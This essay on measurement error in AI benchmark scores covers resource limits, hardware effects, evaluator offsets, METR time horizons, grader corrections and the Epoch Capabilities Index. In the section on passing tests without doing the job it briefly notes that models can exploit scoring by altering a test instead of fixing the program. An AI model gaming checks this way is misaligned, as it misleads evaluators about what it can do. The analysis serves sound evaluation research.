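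A brief spike in resource use that ends a promising attempt causes a measurement error, which evaluators should prevent, but a limit that rules out some ways of solving a task changes what the benchmark measures. For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data science packages, which takes more memory than the strict limit allows, while others write the mathematics themselves and stay within it. Tight limits favor the second approach, so no single correction would be right for all models. Anthropic found that more resources helped all the Claude models it tested, but by different amounts.

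The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their resource settings. That threshold is probably too low when the harnesses also differ, because Anthropic used the same harness throughout.

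Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Evaluators must run the models again after an update that changes the first digit of the version number, but they can regrade the old attempts if only the second digit changes. Anthropic reports in its system card that the new version also reduced the differences between harnesses, but *Finding the Right Fit* still found a 30-point gap on tasks from this version.

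### Different hardware at temperature zero

The type of processor can change a model's answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 hardware settings, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests handled together). With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the settings on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each run would have about the same standard deviation. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.0 point.

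The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. GPUs split long sums in ways that depend on the hardware and the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" was more likely than "have" under one setting, while under another "have" was ahead by a very small margin. One different word can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

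*The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who argue that a model's calculation is often repeatable for a given batch of requests, but that the batch depends on what other users send at the same moment. A customer of a shared service can therefore get different answers to identical requests. This helps explain why Bjarnason and colleagues still found run-to-run error at temperature zero.

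Rerunning a test on the same machine never reveals how the answers would differ on another evaluator's hardware. An evaluator with dedicated hardware may get the same answers on every run and conclude that there is no run-to-run error.

Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs at a higher temperature. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between hardware settings on AIME fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs to 0.4 with 64. Evaluators can instead calculate with 32-bit numbers. At temperature zero, this reduced the standard deviation to 0 on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500, but it doubled the memory and time required. The researchers didn't test models with more than 70 billion parameters, so the effect on the largest models may differ. Neither remedy would help with a strict memory limit, which lowers the expected score on every run.

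### Epoch AI and the developers as separate laboratories

An evaluator's harness, hardware, prompts and scoring rules can together make its scores too high or too low. This bias corresponds to a laboratory's systematic error in nuclear data. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with the results of its independent runs. The comparison can be read as a check for this kind of error.

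For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best-performing model that it had also tested itself. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral hadn't published one, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
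| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the difference by its standard error. None of the eight differences was significant at the 5% level, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

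Each of these tests could detect only a large discrepancy. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a discrepancy must exceed 5 points to be significant, so a developer whose scores were 2 points too high would almost always pass. Analyzing the differences together is more informative, but requires a model of the scores.

### Estimating an evaluator's offset

The simplest model has one term for each source:

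score = model's ability + evaluator's offset + noise

An evaluator's offset is the amount by which its scores are too high or too low for every model. If two evaluators test the same model, subtracting one score from the other cancels the model's ability and leaves the difference between their offsets, plus noise. Averaging these differences over several models that both evaluators tested reduces the noise but not the offsets.

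The seven scores that developers published were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, which gives a 95% interval for the average of about 0.2 to 2.1 points. This interval doesn't use Epoch's standard errors because they appear to include variation from the choice of questions, which cancels here since both sides used the same 198. The differences also vary less than those standard errors would suggest. With Epoch's standard errors, the average would have an uncertainty of about 1.0 point and could easily be chance.

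Six of the seven differences are positive, which is weak evidence of an offset. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight. If the offset is real, developers may be using prompts that suit their models better, or Epoch's setup may be losing a few correct answers. The comparison uses Epoch's scores as the reference, so it wouldn't reveal a bias in Epoch's own method, as Epoch acknowledges.

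It also can't show whether any particular developer's scores are too high, because each developer has only one shared model. When evaluators test only their own models, a high score could come from a good model or a generous test. Leaderboards can have a similar problem with contributors, the people who submit models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) attributed about 9% of the variation in Open LLM Leaderboard scores to the contributor. They warn that this share mixes several things, including how contributors trained and documented their models, so it isn't an estimate of evaluator offsets.

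Two evaluators need more shared models to detect a difference between their offsets when scores are noisier. If the differences between their scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 1 point, as for these seven models on GPQA-Diamond, they need about 10 shared models for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference in offset. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where each score has a rerun standard error of 1.6 points, two evaluators using the same harness would need about 7 shared models for the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference. If they used different harnesses, they would need about 28, because the harness's effect varies by model and would add 3.5 points of variation to each score.

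Two evaluators can learn only how far apart they are. A third can suggest which of them is unusual, as in this invented example:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 74 | 70 | 71 |
| Model 2 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| Model 3 | 56 | 51 | 52 |
| Average | 65 | 61 | 61 |

After we allow for each model's ability and each evaluator's offset, the remaining noise is about 0.9 points per score. A's average is 4 points above each of the others, give or take 0.7. If the three work independently, an error by A is more likely than two errors of the same size by B and C. But if B and C use the same faulty harness, A may be the only one that is right. We therefore still need an anchor, or an assumption about the average offset, to estimate each evaluator's offset.

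As with unrecognized uncertainty in nuclear data, even a rough estimate of how much evaluators differ in general requires about ten evaluators that have all tested several of the same models.

Anthropic's system card gives the public leaderboard's results beside the company's own. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's score was 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's for Opus 5 and 2.5 points lower for Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it was 1.0 point lower for Opus 5 and 3.3 points higher for Fable 5. Both sides used Claude Code as the harness. The differences average almost zero, so there is no sign that Anthropic's setup tended to produce higher scores, but four differences are too few to rule out an offset of 3 points in either direction.

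Evaluators don't have to estimate an offset statistically if they know its cause. Fable 5.1 sometimes refuses tasks related to biology or hacking, so Vals AI let two older Claude models take over when this happened. *Claude Fable 5.1* (Vals AI, 2026) reports a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 85.02% if these attempts count normally and 79.03% if they all count as failures. The older models took over in 23 of 267 attempts, and the 6-point difference means 16 of the 23 succeeded. Because Vals AI published both scores, readers can compare another evaluator's score with the one that follows the same rule.

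## METR's time horizon: errors that change with task length

Unlike an evaluator's offset, a laboratory's systematic error in the uranium example could change smoothly with the neutrons' energy. To model errors this way on a benchmark, evaluators need a quantity that orders the tasks as energy orders the uranium measurements. They must be able to measure it without using any AI's scores, and the errors should change gradually with it. The clearest candidate is the time a skilled person takes to complete each task.

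METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI models by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Most research on the time horizon's errors concerns a set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

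METR hires professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale (the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours). Each AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

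Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p(t) is the model's chance of success. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

For example, h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 are close to METR's March 2026 fit for Claude Opus 4.6. The curve gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 70% on three-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

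t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, this is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

The curve is so shallow that small errors in success rates cause large errors in the horizon. If a lenient test raised the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, and shifted the rates at other lengths to match, the horizon would go from 12 hours to almost 24.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. On tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

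### Intervals and current estimates

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. The program draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It refits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the whole process many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons, and it covers both question-sampling error and run-to-run error.

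The question-sampling error is large. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. More attempts at the same tasks would do little to reduce this uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. If the attempts were independent given the task's length, this would happen about 60% of the time.

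Intervals widen as a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

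METR published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a factor-of-two error in a horizon is equivalent to less than four months of progress.

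### Errors in the human times

Physicists can measure a neutron's energy far more accurately than METR can measure how long a task takes. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate instead. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Cotra notes that long tasks more often have estimated times, so the error in measured task length probably grows with length.

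Random errors in the recorded task times can bias the time horizon. When many tasks have noisy times, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. If a task really takes 8 hours but is recorded as taking 16, a model that solves it gets credit for a 16-hour task. This tends to raise the horizons of the best models, which depend most on the longest tasks.

METR estimated the size of this bias in two ways. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds noise to the human times, measures how much the horizon moves, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any value from zero to 60%.

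Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if the slowest people give up on a hard task, its recorded time is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The two corrections are similar in size but may not cancel, because the first mainly affects the best models.

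The same reanalysis shows how much it matters whether the errors are independent. Including the uncertainty in each task's human time widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%, perhaps partly because resampling the tasks already captures some of this noise. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error could arise if all the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow.

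An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, because it multiplies every horizon equally. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Suppose METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, so that 10-minute tasks have the right time but tasks recorded as 10 hours would take a typical professional 20. If the recorded horizon rose from 10 minutes to 10 hours in two years, it doubled every 4.1 months, while the true horizon rose to 20 hours and doubled every 3.5 months. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that the available data can't test, and has asked METR for data that can.

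### Few long tasks and a rigid curve

When a suite has few long tasks, the choice of those tasks can change a model's horizon. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, but generally changed other models' horizons by only 5–10%. Most of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of work.

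The first suite had the same problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours. Its horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced that suite with Time Horizon 1.1 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals. But short horizons fell and longer ones rose. Correcting an error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would have moved them all in the same direction.

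With a logistic curve, errors at one task length also affect the estimate at another. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. METR (2026) noted that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when it does better on the tasks it usually fails.

The same thing happens with very short tasks. The curve predicts that a model will almost never fail them, so a few failures make the fitted slope much shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Similarly, a faulty test that rejects correct answers to one-minute tasks could make a model look better at 12-hour ones.

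METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. The method that best predicted results on new task families used the same slope for every model, which gave a horizon of a little over 8 hours. This variation is within the published interval, but the interval doesn't include the choice of fitting method as a separate source of error.

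### Passing the test without doing the job

Automated tests can accept software that a person would reject. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. METR also reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

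The effect on the horizon depends on how the rejection rate varies with task length. In the 12-hour example, if reviewers rejected one in five passing solutions at every length, the horizon would fall to about 5 hours. If they rejected half at every length, the model would have no 50% horizon, because its success rate would be below 50% even on one-second tasks. Rejecting half is implausible for the shortest tasks, which usually have a single right answer. Long tasks leave more room for hidden faults and poor structure, so the rejection rate probably rises with length. The figure of one half is an average for a different benchmark and doesn't show how steeply the rate rises. Maintainers also reject some human-written solutions, so a fair comparison would subject those to the same review.

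Models can also exploit the scoring, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the program. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before rescoring them. Any exploits they miss count as successes. In a long run, a model has more chances to find a loophole and reviewers have more to read, so missed exploits may be more common on long tasks.

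Some errors lower the scores on long tasks instead. For example, a model may run out of its allowance of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, before it finishes. METR checks for this too.

### A smooth error term beside the curve

None of the METR analyses described here includes a smooth error term like the one in the uranium example, but adding one is straightforward on paper. In terms of the logit, the model would be

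ln(p/(1 − p)) = β ln(h/t) + d(t)

where p is now the success rate that the tests report, and d(t) is the amount by which faulty tests, missed exploits and wrong human times distort it. Evaluators could define d by its values at 1 minute, 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, with straight lines between them on the logarithmic scale. Each value might have a prior of 0 ± 0.5, which near 50% means that the reported success rate could be off by about 12 percentage points. A further condition would keep d from bending sharply.

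The difficulty is that ability also changes smoothly with length. If d is a straight line, a + b ln t, then the right-hand side becomes

(β ln h + a) − (β − b) ln t

which is another logistic curve, with a different slope and a different horizon. The table shows two explanations of the 12-hour example. In one, the tests are accurate. In the other, d is zero at 1 minute and rises to 0.8 at 12 hours, and the true horizon is only 4 hours:

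| Task length | Reported success | True success if the tests are accurate | True success if d rises with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 66% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 31% |

Both explanations predict exactly the same scores, so more tasks or more attempts of the same kind can't favor one over the other. The smoothness condition doesn't help either, because it penalizes bends and a straight line has none. Only the prior on the size of d makes the second explanation less plausible, and only slightly, because an error of 0.8 is 1.6 standard deviations from zero.

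Testing more AI models wouldn't remove these errors, because all the models attempt the same tasks, with the same human times and the same tests. Five uranium experiments that share one error have the same problem. Correcting the errors would probably leave the ranking of the models unchanged, but it would change their time horizons in hours.

Independent checks on long tasks can distinguish between the two explanations. If expert reviewers examine passing solutions to 20 different 12-hour tasks and the tests are accurate, the reviewers should accept all 20. If d rises as in the table, only 62% of passes are genuine, so the reviewers should reject seven or eight, and the chance that they reject none is less than one in ten thousand. Twenty checks on 10-minute tasks would be nearly useless, because even if d rises as in the table, the reviewers would have about a 63% chance of finding nothing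 wrong.

The long tasks therefore need the anchor most, and they also take the most work to check. Reviewers would have to look at failed attempts as well, in case the tests rejected good work. The evaluators could then correct the success rates as they would for any other imperfect grader, using separate error rates for each range of task lengths. Checking the human times is a separate job, and having four people do each of 20 twelve-hour tasks would take 960 hours, or 24 working weeks for one person. A suite may also have fewer than 20 tasks of that length.

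*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam reconstructed the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, and the companies' own tasks are messier than METR's. A gap this large is a good reason to doubt that the horizon applies to everyday work, but it can't be used as an estimate of d because it mixes scoring errors with differences between the tasks.

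### Question difficulty as the axis

Most benchmarks don't record how long humans take on each question, so evaluators might use question difficulty in place of energy. NIST's model of GPQA-Diamond already estimates a difficulty for each question. The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on estimated difficulties, which let it combine many benchmarks, although its units are harder to interpret than hours.

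Physicists determine a neutron's energy separately from the number of fissions it causes. Question difficulty comes from the same scores that contain the errors. If α is a model's ability and θ is a question's difficulty, the usual model with an added error d is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ + d = α − β(θ − d/β)

A scoring error becomes part of a question's estimated difficulty. A wrong answer key makes the question look harder than it is, and a loophole in its test makes it look easier. The fit can be excellent in either case, so it doesn't reveal the error.

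Human time avoids this circularity because it comes from METR's professionals, who work without seeing any AI's results. But how long a task takes people may have little to do with how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier research that found only a weak relationship between the two for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant work. On such tasks, we would have little reason to expect errors to change smoothly with task length.

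On METR's software tasks, the relationship between difficulty for AI models and human time is strong overall, but not at every length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models, then fitted a flexible curve relating it to human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve on all 12 measures, mainly because they gave better estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

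Unlike a straight-line error, a bend like this is visible in the scores, but its cause is still unknown. Tasks in this range may be about equally hard for AI, or their human times may be too noisy to put them in the right order. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the bend, since METR found no clear sign that the noise in its timed attempts varies with task length.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the logistic curve. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on its tasks more reliably than it shows the hours a model can handle.

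Evaluators can compare each task's human time with its difficulty for AI models to decide which tasks to check first. A task that is far harder for the models than its human time suggests may have a broken test or too short a recorded time. One that is far easier may have a loophole or too long a recorded time. This comparison can't reveal an error that affects all tasks of a given length in the same way, so evaluators should also check some long tasks picked at random.

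## A joint estimate of all error sources, and what it changes in a capability claim

A claim that one AI model is better than another can be wrong because of the questions, the runs, the grader or the set-up (the harness, hardware and limits of the test). Most of the studies described so far measure one or two of these sources of error. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* covers more, treating each harness as another wording of the prompt, but its method can't show whether the graders are right.

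Adding human checks of the grader to a model like Messing's would give a joint estimate of all four errors. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a benchmark, so the version below is inferred from the separate methods.

### One unknown for each source

For AI model j and question i, suppose that

chance of a right answer = θⱼ + qᵢⱼ + hⱼ

chance of a pass = sⱼ × (chance of a right answer) + fⱼ × (chance of a wrong answer)

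Here θⱼ is the accuracy the evaluator wants to know, averaged over the wider population of questions and over reasonable set-ups. The term qᵢⱼ is how much easier question i is than average for this model, and hⱼ is how much this set-up raises or lowers the model's accuracy. The grader's true-pass and false-pass rates for this model are sⱼ and fⱼ. Each run is a fresh draw with these probabilities. Real software would do the first sum on the logit scale to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, but the simple sum is close enough for averages.

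Each unknown needs its own kind of evidence: repeated answers for the questions and runs, human checks for s and f, and tests in several harnesses for h. If evaluators skip one of these steps, the estimate of the corresponding unknown stays at its prior.

### Two models on 500 questions

All the figures in this example are invented. Model A scores 76% and model B 72% on the same 500 questions, with five runs each. The run variance averages 0.096 per model. The difference between the two models varies from question to question with a variance of 0.046, after subtracting the run variance. The standard error of the 4-point gap is therefore

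√(0.046/500 + (0.096 + 0.096)/2,500) = 1.3 points

The gap is three times its standard error, so most readers would conclude that A is better.

People then check 200 answers from each model. The grader passed 144 of A's 150 right answers and 5 of its 50 wrong ones. For B, it passed 134 of 140 right answers and 3 of 60 wrong ones. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to each model separately gives

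A: (0.76 − 0.10)/(0.96 − 0.10) = 76.7%

B: (0.72 − 0.05)/(0.957 − 0.05) = 73.9%

The gap shrinks to 2.9 points and its standard error grows to 2.8. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 8.5, and the probability that A is better falls from 99.9% to 84%.

The table gives the posterior for each error, in percentage points. A positive number means the source made the score or the gap too large.

| Source | Error in A's score | Error in B's score | Error in the gap |
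|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0 ± 1.6 | 0 ± 1.6 | 0 ± 1.1 |
| Runs | 0 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 1.0 |
| Grader | −0.7 ± 1.8 | −1.9 ± 1.6 | +1.1 ± 2.4 |
| Set-up | 0 ± 3.5 | 0 ± 3.5 | 0 ± 4.9 |
| Corrected value, this set-up only | 76.7 ± 2.5 | 73.9 ± 2.4 | 2.9 ± 2.8 |
| Corrected value, any set-up | 76.7 ± 4.3 | 73.9 ± 4.2 | 2.9 ± 5.7 |

If the claim covers only this set-up, the grader accounts for almost three-quarters of the variance in the gap. Most of that comes from uncertainty in its true-pass rates, estimated at 96.0% and 95.7%. Each rate is uncertain by about 1.6 or 1.7 points, and because three-quarters of all answers are right, a small error in the rate affects many marks.

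The set-up row uses Messing's estimate of 3.5 points for harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both models ran in a single harness, so the scores contain no information about this error and its posterior equals its prior.

In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included every error source. In this example, the usual standard error of 1.3 is 54% smaller than the full 2.8, so the invented numbers aren't extreme. The choice of correction matters little, provided it treats each model separately. If people picked the 400 answers at random, prediction-powered inference also applies and gives a gap of 3.0 with a standard error of about 2.6.

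### Using the separate estimates

An evaluator who published only "2.9 ± 2.8" would have been honest about the uncertainty, but nobody could tell from it how to reduce it. With the separate estimates, the evaluator can work out what each purchase would achieve:

| Next step | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.85 |
| Ten runs instead of five | 2.76 |
| 1,000 questions instead of 500 | 2.65 |
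| 400 human checks per model instead of 200 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 human checks per model | 1.83 |

More human checks would reduce the standard error most, but even with unlimited checks it would still be about 1.5, and a gap of 2.9 would be only borderline significant. To establish whether the gap is real, the evaluator needs more checks first and then more questions. Checking both models' answers to the same questions would also help, because an error in the answer key would often affect both scores and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

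Messing recommends running a small pilot study that varies everything likely to vary in practice, before spending the main budget. In those experiments, one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of judge.

Errors must be added differently for a claim about a fixed threshold, because none of them cancel as they can when two models are compared. Suppose a customer will buy A only if its accuracy is above 73%. The raw score, with only question and run errors included, gives a 98% probability that it is. Including the grader's errors lowers the probability to 93%, and if the customer will also use a different harness, it falls to 81%.

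Readers can also leave out errors that don't concern them. Someone who cares only about these 500 questions can drop the first row, which lowers the standard error of the gap to 2.6.

### Why runs dominate some results and questions others

Wang found that run-to-run error is usually larger than question-sampling error when evaluators compare two models. Other results, including Messing's analysis of MMLU, suggest that the choice of questions matters most. In the invented example both are true, as these standard errors for the uncorrected scores show:

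| | Questions | Runs, one per question | Runs, five per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Gap between A and B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Here the paired comparison cancels about three-quarters of the question variance but adds the two run variances. With one run per question, run error and question error are equal in A's score, but run error is twice as large as question error in the gap. With five runs, most of the error in A's score clearly comes from the questions.

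A developer who wants to know whether a small change improved a model should therefore start by adding runs. In this example, the two errors in the gap are equal at about four runs per question, and further runs soon stop being worth their cost. In one of Wang's examples, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point differed on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the answers from five consecutive checkpoints of each version raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Extra runs help much less when the goal is to publish a single score that applies to new questions.

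### Priors that decide the answer

Evaluators could choose priors that give the result they want. The example is quite vulnerable to this, because the answer depends on how much the grader's error rates may differ between A and B. The table shows the gap under four priors for that difference, each applied to both the true-pass and the false-pass rate:

| Prior for the difference in error rates | Gap | Probability that A is better |
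|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 4.5 ± 1.5 | 99.9% |
| 0 ± 2 points | 4.2 ± 2.0 | 98% |
| 0 ± 5 points | 3.6 ± 2.5 | 92% |
| No limit | 2.9 ± 2.8 | 84% |

The human checks are too imprecise to show which of these rows is right. In them, A's false-pass rate is 5 points above B's, with a standard error of 5 points on the difference. A company that sells model A would prefer the first row and could accurately say that the checks found no significant difference between the two models' false-pass rates.

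Evaluators would still have this freedom without priors. An evaluator who applies one correction to both models has in effect chosen the first row, and one who publishes raw scores has assumed a perfect grader. Choices about judges and prompts allow at least as much freedom. Messing cites a study of text labelled by language models in which a malicious researcher could reverse 68% of the statistically significant effects by picking the right model and prompt. A prior is at least written down, so a critic can change it and rerun the calculation.

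More data also make the prior matter less. If people checked 1,000 answers per model and found the same rates, the second and last rows would be 0.8 points apart instead of 1.3. Evaluators who have checked a grader on ten or more models can estimate how much its error rates usually differ between models and use that as the prior for the next one. A prior of 2 points would be hard to defend without such data, because Fiedler found a judge that separated right answers from wrong ones far better for one model than for another.

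A prior borrowed from another benchmark can also be far too narrow. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in its standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system. The 37-point difference is more than ten times the 3.5 points in the invented example. Evaluators should treat a set-up prior as a placeholder until they have run the models in a second harness.

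### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Less than a week later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it.

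Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian model much like the ones for question difficulty, with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Capability and difficulty have wide, flat priors. Each benchmark has a noise term, with a prior centered on about 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%. The noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%, so 10 points at 50% becomes 8 points at 80%.

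That single term has to cover error from the questions, the runs, the grader and the harness, as well as differences in what models are good at. On a 500-question benchmark, question and run errors together come to only about 2 points at a score of 50%. If a benchmark's noise is near 10 points, most of it must come from the other sources, but the index can't separate them.

The structure of the statistical model determines whether a shared error distorts the estimate of a benchmark's difficulty or of an AI model's capability. If a grader is too generous to every model, the benchmark looks easier than it is and the ranking hardly changes. If a developer reports only its most flattering results, its model's scores are too high on several benchmarks, and its estimated capability in the index is too high as well. Epoch AI acknowledges the risk of cherry-picked scores and reduces it by running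 its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

In its September 2026 figures, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If the two November models have intervals about as wide and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the difference between them is plus or minus 4.5 points. The top of the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a "tie" would be compatible with either model being about four months ahead.

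The errors are probably not independent, though. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two anchors have no uncertainty and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If Epoch has overestimated the distance between the anchors by 5%, a model that should score 174 will score about 2 points too low. Both November models would shift together, leaving their difference unchanged. The September intervals fit this pattern, at about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is next to an anchor, and over 6 points wide for Fable 5.

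To compare two models on this index, evaluators therefore need the posterior for the difference between their scores, which comes out of the same calculation, rather than subtracting published intervals. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives direct comparison of models as one reason for adopting the new method.

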